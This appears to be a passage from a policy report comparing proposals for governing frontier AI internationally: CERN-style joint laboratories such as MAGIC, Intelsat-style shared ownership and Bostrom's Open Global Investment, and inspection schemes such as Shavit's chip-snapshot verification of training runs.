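An AI authority would face the same problem of who gives up what first. American companies would want to keep their lead until controls were working in China, but China would not want to accept controls that preserved that lead. Detection would also be harder than the consultants expected it to be for uranium. In 1946 hardly anyone had an ordinary commercial use for a uranium enrichment plant, but companies now need large data centres to run models they have already trained. Inspectors who found a data centre outside the authority's control could not tell whether it was being used for prohibited work until they knew what its chips were doing.

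### CERN as a model

Twelve European states founded CERN to pay for physics research that none of them could afford alone. Its members publish their results and do no military work, and they have never tried to stop anyone else from building accelerators. Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, discovered the top quark in 1995 while CERN was running a different kind of machine. CERN's largest accelerator has no equal because building one would be so expensive, although it would be legal.

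Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists features that European AI researchers believe made CERN successful. An international treaty gives CERN stable, long-term funding that is entirely public, and each member country sends both a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body. These features would also help a shared AI laboratory run well, but they provide no way to restrain people outside it.

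CERN may have had a small part in arms control. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, suggests that the United States backed the laboratory partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It would give European physicists, including West Germans, an accelerator to work on but no test reactors. Seifert calls his account a patchwork of inferences, so it is weak evidence. If he is right, CERN restrained dangerous research by offering scientists harmless work instead. That works only if they find the harmless work at least as attractive, and an AI researcher with an offer from a leading company might not.

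### From a bigger laboratory to the only one

In a 2017 *New York Times* essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an international AI project modelled on CERN that would teach machines to read with real understanding. He thought this was too large a task for a university laboratory because it combined several problems, each of which could occupy a laboratory for a lifetime. Companies, he believed, preferred narrow tasks such as placing advertisements. CERN had thousands of scientists, while OpenAI then had about 50 staff. Marcus hoped that an international project would make AI a public good, and he did not propose restrictions on other developers.

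In October 2023, Marcus wrote in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance* that his original argument also applied to safety research, because the problems were too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough for the largest companies. He still wanted the laboratory to supplement private development rather than replace it, with licences and an international agency to restrain the companies.

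That April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and a small shareholder in Anthropic, had used his *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* to call for a monopoly on developing superintelligence. He imagined "the Island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, where experts would try to build it. All other attempts would be illegal, and nothing could leave the Island for commercial use until its makers had proved it safe. Narrow AI could be developed outside the Island, under rules like those for new medicines.

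Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for removing the profit motive from potentially dangerous research, though CERN never had to take particle physics away from profitable companies, as the Island would have to do with AI. He wanted a practical plan to turn the leading developers into a CERN-like organisation, and he urged them to merge voluntarily, citing the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a rival. Two months later the British government made him chair of a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, which tests the companies' models and leaves development to them.

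*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published in October 2023, turned a monopoly like Hogarth's into an outline for an institution with four features:

- **Exclusive:** it would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while member states banned training runs above a compute threshold everywhere else.
- **Safety-focused:** it would aim to build systems that were safe by design, however long that took.
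- **Secure:** it would be among the best protected sites on Earth.
- **Collective:** many states would support it and share its benefits.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wanted one dominant project without a ban on the others. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he described a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and grow. It would first develop chips and data centres secure against the most capable states. Its members would then pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on a plan for making AI more capable. They would do all this before combining their computing power and trade secrets to build AI far beyond human level. Finally, they would share its benefits, often by giving people access to weaker versions.

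This order is the most useful part of Brundage's plan, because a project that pooled capabilities before it could protect them would be an extremely valuable target for thieves. Outsiders could still compete, but he hoped the project's lead would be so large that they could not catch up even by neglecting safety. In the race model, a lead that large lets the leader take full precautions. The plan is therefore safe only while the lead lasts, and early on the members would still be rivals.

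Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always hoped the best researchers would collaborate in an international equivalent of CERN and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". He would support a pause if everyone else agreed to one. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the writer Robert Wright's reply that this is easy to say, because nobody expects the others to agree soon. Hassabis thought that even a pause by the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world accepted some minimum standards.

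### The European version

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European CERN for AI in July 2024, mainly to help Europe catch up. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) set out how such a laboratory could operate. Under this plan, it would be a Joint Undertaking, the legal form the EU already uses for EuroHPC. Its managers would fund several risky approaches to trustworthy general-purpose AI at once, in the style of the American research agency ARPA. Governments and companies would pay for it, and like-minded countries outside the EU could take part.

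The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* compares this to a third of the EU's seven-year research fund, and argues that smaller efforts such as EuroHPC have not made Europe competitive. A large, secure laboratory might do safety research that a scattered network could not. But it would not stop American or Chinese companies from training any model, and if it came close to the leading developers, it would be another competitor.

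### How far the meanings diverge

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, listed 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label "CERN for AI". Some were meant as a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, others as an international institute to test models, a way to keep European computing competitive, or a joint project to build frontier AI. The label does not always refer to a central site. Science|Business reported that the EU's scientific advisers used it for an institute spread across Europe that would give academics more computing power and data. CLAIRE, a network of European researchers, has used the phrase since 2018 for publicly owned infrastructure, according to its *CERN for AI*.

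The table compares some of these proposals by how much they would restrict people outside the laboratory.

| Proposal | What the laboratory would do | What others could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2017 | Teach machines to read and share the results | Anything |
| CLAIRE, since 2018 | Provide public infrastructure for European research | Anything |
| Hogarth's Island, 2023 | Try to build superintelligence in isolation | Develop narrow AI |
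| MAGIC, 2023 | Carry out all training above a compute threshold | Develop narrow AI and smaller models |
| Brundage | Gradually combine the leading companies' work | Compete from far behind |
| Petropoulos and colleagues, 2025 | Build trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe | Anything |

A politician can support a "CERN for AI" without supporting any limit on AI companies, so the phrase's wide appeal is poor evidence that governments would accept the Island or MAGIC.

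### Staff, training runs and results at MAGIC

Under the proposed MAGIC treaty, researchers who wanted to work at the laboratory would have to pass a selection process that considered expertise, conflicts of interest, security and international balance. Staff would belong to separate groups that knew only their own part of the work, and managers would monitor their private lives for signs of bribery or threats. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. After leaving, researchers could not do similar work elsewhere. This condition would require a change of law in California, where many leading developers are based and most such clauses are void.

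A country could belong to MAGIC without having any of its citizens on the research staff. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted as many countries as possible to enforce the ban but only a few people to see the most dangerous research. They expected countries to accept this in return for a safer world and a share of the benefits.

The laboratory would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 were those at the level of GPT-4. It would then look for designs whose workings researchers could understand and whose abilities had known limits. One candidate was "cognitive emulation", which imitates human reasoning. Conjecture, the company where Miotti worked at the time, was developing it. The laboratory would have to match existing models with a system that it could prove safe before slowly building more capable ones. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.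 The plan does not explain how the laboratory would obtain the companies' models.

Suppose a team wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* suggests for everyone else. Staff would monitor the run constantly and abort it if dangerous abilities appeared. But the plan doesn't specify an official, board or vote to approve the run, the institution's most important decision.

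A director could approve a training run quickly but would have more power than most heads of government. If 40 member countries all had to agree, and each had an independent 95% chance of saying yes, they would approve the run only 13% of the time. A simple majority would almost always approve it, even if the few countries that objected had the best experts. Governments could instead require broad agreement to start a run but let a small safety panel stop one. This would make mistakes less likely to be catastrophic, but a hostile country with a seat on the panel could repeatedly block the work.

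Hausenloy and colleagues expected that if the run succeeded, members would first receive scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, from narrow systems, rather than the model itself. Once staff had checked that a discovery was safe to release, the laboratory could give it to every member at almost no extra cost. Much later, member states might use safe general-purpose systems and share the profits, though the plan contains no formula for dividing them.

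The laboratory would share its methods much less freely than its discoveries. A technique that makes a small, well-understood model more capable could do the same for a large, dangerous one, so staff would vet research before showing it even to scientists from member countries. MAGIC would therefore lack open publication, one of CERN's most attractive features.

### Who would control the laboratory

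Putting all frontier AI in one place reduces the risk that a careless company will cause a disaster, but it gives the leaders of a coup, a corrupt director or a dominant member state more to seize. Brundage thinks countries can centralize the technology and still spread control over it, as they do with electricity companies that have a local monopoly. He suggested that the public help set rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk is acceptable, and that the most serious decisions require approval from the widest range of people.

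He also saw that a country or company with a secret AI project might vote to delay the laboratory while its own project caught up, so he proposed letting randomly chosen people make some of the decisions. They would have less to gain from delay, but they would depend heavily on the staff to explain what they were deciding. CERN offers little guidance here because its members have never had to share control of something that could let one of them dominate the others.

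The MAGIC proposal suggested putting the laboratory in Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. This might keep either power from hosting the laboratory, but Singapore could not defend it against either of them. The 1946 plan dealt with this risk by spreading the authority's plants among countries. MAGIC could do something similar with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which the proposal mentions as an alternative, but each extra site would also need protection.

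### Theft and the loss of competition

The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. The project kept its secrets from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which used it in its first nuclear test. An AI laboratory with staff from many countries would be at least as tempting a target for those countries' intelligence services. If each of 500 researchers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%.

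Brundage proposed dividing the project's technical secrets among its teams, so that one spy could not take everything. He worried that too much division would make the project harder for outsiders to trust. It would also hinder safety researchers, who may need to understand how the parts work together. The project could instead rely on a large advantage in computing power, which would limit what a thief could train with stolen methods. That advantage would not help much if the thief stole a finished model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

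A monopoly also removes some useful competition. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They accepted slower progress to stop unsafe systems from winning customers. But a sole laboratory can become attached to a mistaken theory, and nobody outside it would be able to train a comparable model and show that the theory is wrong.

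A single laboratory could keep much of the benefit of competition by having separate teams check each other's work, as CERN does. At CERN's largest accelerator, the ATLAS and CMS teams built different detectors, so each could check the other's evidence when they found the Higgs boson in 2012. An AI laboratory could similarly give a second team its own budget and computing power and reward it for finding faults in the first team's safety claims. This would cost more, but it would not restart a commercial race.

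### The move from private companies

Seifert counts almost four and a half years from the speech that launched the CERN project to the last founding member's ratification of its treaty. It took that long even though the states involved did not have to close any AI companies and the United States wanted them to succeed. At the same pace, negotiations over an AI laboratory that began in January 2027 would finish in mid-2031. The ban would therefore have to start long before the laboratory opened, or the companies would keep racing during the talks.

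Under the MAGIC proposal, the United States and a few other countries would begin with national bans, which would later become the basis for a treaty. Governments would order cloud companies to block large training runs. This might be technically straightforward, but developers would lose their main business, and the plan offers them no compensation. The proposal explicitly leaves political feasibility aside, although MAGIC depends on it more than on almost anything else.

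Brundage tried harder to give companies a reason to join. He suggested that they might prefer a shared project to heavy regulation or nationalisation, and that chip makers might gain customers if better security features persuaded governments to relax export controls. But he did not settle how companies would profit from what they built together, joking that this was an exercise for the reader. Investors would want an answer before letting a company share its most valuable secrets.

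Companies that joined voluntarily might find the laboratory too slow. Brundage accepted that it could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy and wanted its founders to decide in advance how they would wind it down. After a voluntary merger, companies could go back to working separately, though they would now know one another's secrets. Winding down a monopoly would be more dangerous, since several governments might each try to take the laboratory's best model for themselves.

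### Laboratory or inspectorate first

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 argued that inspection would fail unless an international authority did the dangerous work itself. In 2026, by contrast, someone who had helped draft the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for binding international limits, argued that governments should first agree on what no developer may do, then create an inspectorate like the IAEA, and treat an international laboratory as a distraction.

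On this view, a laboratory that governments might fund would start two or three generations behind the companies and would not slow them down. A laboratory that improved safety would require the leading developers to pause and merge, and their chief executives are unlikely to agree. Even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would probably resist. Setting up a new inspectorate would be much easier than merging companies. Hassabis spoke in favour of a joint laboratory at Davos in January 2026. A month later, at an AI summit in India, he and Sam Altman both called for a body like the IAEA.

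The treaties on the ozone layer support this order. In 1985 governments agreed on general aims, and in 1987 they adopted limits on particular chemicals, which they later tightened with expert advice. The MAGIC proposal cites the same treaties as a precedent, but under them governments restricted chemicals while companies developed substitutes, and no international laboratory was given a monopoly on making refrigerants.

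The case for putting inspectors first assumes that safety depends more on enforcement than on new research, because the known precautions are good enough but companies skip them under pressure. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, inspectors can confirm only that a company has followed rules that may be inadequate. A joint laboratory might then be worth its cost, even if it took years to build.

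An exclusive laboratory such as MAGIC would need an inspectorate from its first day to check that nobody else was training frontier models. A 2024 design described by the Future of Life Institute includes both institutions. Frontier training would move to one facility, and the inspectorate would supervise how that facility shared its models. An inspectorate could start work before such a facility existed and would still be useful if nobody ever built it.

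### Europe's gigafactories

Europe has chosen to spend most heavily on computing centres. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" and described the public-private partnership behind them as like a CERN for AI. The Commission planned for each gigafactory to have about 100,000 advanced chips, which companies and researchers could use to train their own models.

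The Commission is also setting up RAISE, an institute for AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar* recommends giving it a central hub with its own research teams and concentrated computing power, partly because one secure site could control access to dangerous results. The gigafactories are instead meant to make European developers less dependent on American cloud companies. They have no common research programme, and countries can use them without limiting frontier development.

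Gigafactories would also make a monopoly like MAGIC harder to establish. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, running at 40% of their top speed, could exceed MAGIC's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Governments that later wanted to move all frontier training into one laboratory would have to restrict expensive sites they had helped pay for.

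## Shared ownership of the leading developer

One country or its companies could keep the lead in developing AGI while everyone else receives shares, votes and part of the income. This would be less disruptive than an international laboratory, which would take frontier AI away from the companies that build it. Governments set up this kind of arrangement for communications satellites in 1964, and two recent proposals would do something similar with AGI.

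### How Intelsat divided costs and votes

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a worldwide satellite system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the country chose to build one with other countries. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries.

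On 20 August 1964, governments began signing the agreements that created Intelsat. Each member's quota set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. The table uses the quotas and the $200 million budget in UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

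| | Quota (%) and votes | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5 million |
| Italy | 2.2 | $4.4 million |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4 million |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | $4 million |
| Ten others | 5.7 | $11.4 million |

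COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, held the American quota and managed the system. It bought satellites from whichever companies made the best offers. If offers were equally good, it was supposed to spread the contracts among member countries roughly in line with their quotas.

The governing committee tried to agree unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the American vote was enough. But 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, required at least 12.5 votes in addition to the largest member's.

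To approve a large contract, the United States needed 73.5 votes, its own 61 plus 12.5 from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so it also needed some European support. Britain's 8.4 votes would have been enough. If every European member refused, the United States could wait. After 60 days without a decision on a contract, a budget item or a launch, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay the contract for two months but could not block it without help. Nobody could pass it against American wishes, because the other members had only 39 votes in total.

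Newcomers could together hold at most 17% of the quotas. The founders' quotas shrank in proportion as others joined, so the American share could fall no lower than 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but from that starting point it could have fallen to 49.9%, and the United States would have lost its majority.

### The terms of 1973

The other members accepted American dominance partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary. It required a conference on permanent terms, and everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management. It also added an assembly in which each country had one vote, and a procedure for members to set up separate regional systems.

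Votes now depended on how much each member used the satellites. Under a proposal in *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), a member with a 3% quota that accounted for 4% of the traffic would buy another 1% of the investment, so that its share matched its use.

America's partners in an AGI project might have less bargaining power later. If AI speeds up AI research, the United States' lead could grow, and it would have little reason to give up votes, a possibility Forethought acknowledges. In that case, the partners would need to secure their safeguards at the start, while the United States still needed their chips and researchers.

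Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. But the United States also controlled the rockets needed to launch satellites. From 1965 it prohibited launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. Intelsat is therefore weak evidence that owning a share of one project stops countries from building a rival. Today, the nearest equivalent to the rockets is the supply of advanced chips.

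Intelsat's members also wanted satellites sooner, so they never had to use their votes to slow development down. But the US government used the project to change the direction of the technology. AT&T favoured medium-orbit satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which worked with cheaper stations that poorer countries could afford.

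### A treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a January 2026 note, sets out a plain-language draft treaty based on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The plan leaves Taiwan out of this group to make it easier for China to join later.

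The founders would divide ownership as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally between countries and half by population
- 23% for later investors, including other governments, companies and individuals

Owners would share profits in proportion to their stakes, but only countries could vote. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the AI. Members could not allow training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project approved them and could check that the resulting AI could not automate much AI research. Non-member countries that observed the compute limit and did not attack members could buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

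As in Intelsat, the United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, what values to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders would have 67%, just enough. If China bought the whole 23% and persuaded every holder of the 10% to vote with it, their combined 33% could not block the founders if all nine voted together. But if one of the smaller founders, with an average share of 1.9%, changed sides, the rest would have only 65.1% and would need support from outside the group.

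The draft does not specify how to count shares that carry no vote. If companies and individuals bought 22 of the 23 percentage points, and the project did not count those shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, or two-thirds, and could make every major decision alone. The note's summary would prevent this by also requiring agreement from two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty text omits that requirement.

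Starting or pausing a training run would not be one of the major decisions. Members would first have to agree by a two-thirds vote on a scaling policy, which sets out the precautions required as models become more capable. If the policy did not require a pause, the United States could decide alone to continue training.

The draft therefore has physical safeguards as well as votes. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it. This would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, at least until the first decryption, after which whoever ran the data centre might be able to copy the model.

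The author calls the plan "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and does not intend to develop it further. The main worries are that the project would be slow and bureaucratic, that it would concentrate power, and that nobody has tried to govern a technology like this before.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would avoid creating a new organisation. Existing companies, or one leading company, would develop AGI and sell shares to people all over the world. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. His fullest example is a single American corporation with these features:

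- **Foreign shareholders:** private investors, pension funds and governments could all buy in, including rivals such as China. No country could own more than, say, 20%.
- **Unequal votes:** anyone could buy shares with one vote each, but shares with ten or more might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.
- **Protection against seizure:** the US government would promise not to nationalise the company, ideally by law or treaty. The company could also put data centres abroad and let, for example, any two-thirds of a group of countries shut its computers down.
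- **Stronger governance:** the board would meet more often and have more resources for internal oversight, and charities would hold some of the shares.
- **Government rules:** the United States could block unsafe products or stop development until the company met safety standards.

Nearly all the restraint on development comes from the last feature. Bostrom calls it the other half of the picture and leaves it mostly to governments.

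Bostrom compares his model with three others. A national project like the Manhattan Project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people and need enormous public funding. A project modelled on CERN might be more acceptable to rival powers, but it would be slow to set up, and its international staff would find it hard to keep secrets. An Intelsat for AGI would also need a treaty and public money, and would give private investors a smaller role. Bostrom thinks that under his model, wealthy and influential investors would help defend the company from seizure. He concedes that some countries would see a joint government project as more legitimate, and that they might pay less American tax on their profits from it.

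He also argues that his model would be more equal than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for a project that Americans owned equally and nobody else owned. But the first figure describes shares in general, and founders and early investors own an unusually large part of AI companies. The coefficients also don't show who gains. A poor American would have an equal stake in the national project but almost nothing in the company, while a poor Kenyan would have almost nothing in either.

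### What investors in Anthropic received

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to sell shares on the stock market. According to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026), the company raised a record $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each.

Buyers of Anthropic's shares received a claim on its future value but little control over the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and one special share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries the other 50.1%. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the board. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' share entitles its holder to any profits. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the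 founders' votes do not depend on how much of Anthropic they own and that issuing new shares cannot dilute them.

The founders also have ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the votes. If they vote together, they have about 61%, almost the same as the United States had in Intelsat in 1964. Unlike the United States, Anthropic's founders do not need another 12.5% from other voters. The main check on them is the trust's power over the board.

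A government that had bought every share in the offering would own about 5% of Anthropic and have roughly 6.5% of the general votes. Even a much smaller purchase could be difficult. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and that bankers had said existing backers would get priority. Large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately.

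Foreigners can now invest in Anthropic much more easily, as Bostrom hoped, but the public offering did not spread control widely. His model allows founders to have extra votes, although he would prefer both profits and votes to be widely shared.

### Whether owners would slow development

At first, selling shares helps a developer build AI faster. Ortutay reports that Anthropic was not yet profitable under standard accounting rules and had signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure. It needs to raise money and increase its revenue to pay for them, and investors will usually want new models to reach customers soon.

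Forethought accepts that its project would also speed up AI at first, since it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead that the project could pause at the most dangerous stage. This depends on the members choosing to pause after spending more than anyone before them to get there.

Anthropic's owners have not prevented it from slowing down a little. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company had warned investors that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced a six-week delay to its next model. Investors who disliked the decision could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders, and neither could investors who wanted a delay of a year.

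Foreign ownership could also make a race safer by reducing how much the loser stands to lose. In the earlier example from the 2013 race model, the rival's enmity was 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 60%. If the rival's shares in the leader returned a fifth of what it would lose by coming second, its enmity would fall to 0.4. The leader could then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50%. But if the rival thought there was only an even chance that the host government would honour the shares, the chance of disaster would be about 56%. This is why Bostrom strongly emphasises protecting investors.

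But dividends would not compensate China for military inferiority. Bostrom says that foreign shareholding on its own is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their projects. He thinks it might persuade them to stop if everyone saw the race as extremely dangerous. Under Forethought's plan, China would have to stop frontier training in return for a minority stake in a US-controlled project. It could refuse and keep building. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, running at 40% of its top speed, could reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in about a year.

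Both plans therefore need a separate way to restrain outsiders. Forethought's plan would ban large training runs and cut off trade with countries that break the ban. Bostrom says that none of the models he compares would prevent rival projects by itself, and suggests that the United States could restrict rivals' chips or license only one company. Shared ownership would not enforce such limits, though it might make other governments more willing to accept them.

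### The host government's power

A foreign shareholder also has to trust the government of the country where the company is based. That government could nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom points out that the United States can already limit foreign investors' voting rights in companies important to national security.

The government can also leave foreigners' shares alone and still take away much of what they hoped to gain. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using two models, but it did not seize any property. Courts can provide some protection. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that the US defence department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. But the ruling does not show what a court would do if a president claimed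 that a company was about to build superintelligence.

Protecting investors could also make it harder to stop a dangerous project. For example, Bostrom's model would allow the United States to ban all frontier training for five years as a safety measure, but shareholders might lose most of their money and argue that the ban was expropriation. If a treaty entitled them to compensation, a government might hesitate to impose such a ban. The foreign shutdown switches would not cause this problem, because other countries could not use them to keep the computers running.

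### People with no money to invest

Anthropic's market value reached about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is around $213 for every person on Earth. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, though the governments of the poorest countries have the least money to do so.

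Forethought's 10% reserve would reach everyone whose country was in good standing, unless their government kept the money. If the project were worth as much as Anthropic and 195 countries qualified, a country of one million people would receive shares worth about $460 per person, while India would receive about $11 per person. The amounts differ because half the reserve is split equally among countries, regardless of population.

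The Windfall Clause would require a company to share its largest profits even with people who owned no part of it. Bostrom relies more on taxation, but most of the tax would go to the country where the company is based. In his example that country is the United States, so people in poorer countries would depend on it to send some of the money abroad.

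## Inspection and the response to violations

A cap on training, an exclusive laboratory and a trade of chips for restraint all fail if nobody detects a country's violations or responds to them. Many proposals therefore included an inspectorate like the IAEA. On 22 May 2023, six days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he and two colleagues proposed such an inspectorate in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. Any project above a set level of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a model.

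OpenAI expected companies to adopt parts of the system voluntarily first, individual countries to make them compulsory next, and the international authority to come last. The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave each country to decide what an AI may say. OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Such a limit would be much harder for an inspector to check than a limit on compute, because capability has no agreed unit. OpenAI did not want to ban superintelligence, and thought a ban would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

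OpenAI hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make inspection practical, but it did not explain what inspectors would do at a data centre. A computer scientist at Harvard had published a detailed proposal for this two months earlier.

### How inspectors could check a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way for a developer to prove that it has not trained a forbidden model, without showing anyone its models or data. The scheme has three parts:

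- **On the chip:** built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. The owner keeps the copy. The chip records only a hash, a short fingerprint that matches the copy but does not reveal what is in it.
- **At the data centre:** the developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
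- **In the supply chain:** governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a secret stock.

The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a country owns 100,000 H100s and uses 314 of them at full speed for a year, which adds up to about 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, so there is a 95% chance that it has saved at least one in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 0.3% chance of containing evidence. After n checks,

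chance of missing the run = (1 − 0.00298)ⁿ

With 771 checks a year, the chance of missing the run falls to 10%. For the same chance, a run about 13 times as large would require 60 checks a year, and one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, would require about 24,000. Snapshots from before a run passes the legal limit can't be used to show a violation, so all these figures assume that the developer continues training until the run reaches twice the limit.

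Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the whole world would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. But if governments lowered the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues propose, the inspectorate would need about 2,300.

### An inspection that ends in a dispute

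Belmora is an invented country that has signed a treaty with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. It declares 100,000 chips at five sites. An inspection under Shavit's scheme might go like this:

1. The inspectorate compares the declaration with the chip makers' sales records and picks 64 serial numbers at random for the month.
2. Belmora does not want foreigners in its data centres, so it removes the storage drives and sends the chosen servers to a neutral site.
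3. Inspectors confirm each serial number, which shows that Belmora has not secretly resold the chip. They read the stored fingerprints and look for physical damage, a sign that somebody has interfered with the recording.
4. Belmora matches each fingerprint to a training transcript. On computers that both sides trust, they rerun parts of the training to test whether the transcript would really have produced the snapshot. Rerunning all of it would use as much compute as the original.

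One fingerprint matches no transcript. Belmora says the chip was modelling the climate. This could be true, because Shavit found no simple way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computing and accepted that some chips would need an exemption. The inspectors ask to see the rest of the site, but Belmora refuses because it also does military work in the building.

Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. But an innocent government with military secrets would also refuse, and no further test on the chip can show whether a government that refuses is guilty.

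*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear test bans that what counts as enough proof is partly a political choice. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley wants governments to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what will follow, with a jointly run technical body to examine the evidence. Belmora would then find it harder to dispute the rules, though it could still deny the facts.

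### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 technical methods by how close they are to use. The table lists the main ones, along with human sources, which inspectors would also need.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Need many staff and cannot be continuous |
| Satellite images and power records | Usable now for large sites | Cannot tell AI training from other computing |
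| Spies and whistleblowers | Usable now | Somebody has to know and be willing to talk |
| Registry of new chips | Near-term | Misses many chips already sold |
| Checks on a chip's location | Near-term | A determined state might fake the signal |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Needs research | The owner can attack the hardware |
| Cryptographic proof of a training run | Needs research | No version works at frontier scale |
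| Joint approval of each run by several governments' cryptographic keys | Speculative | No prototype exists |

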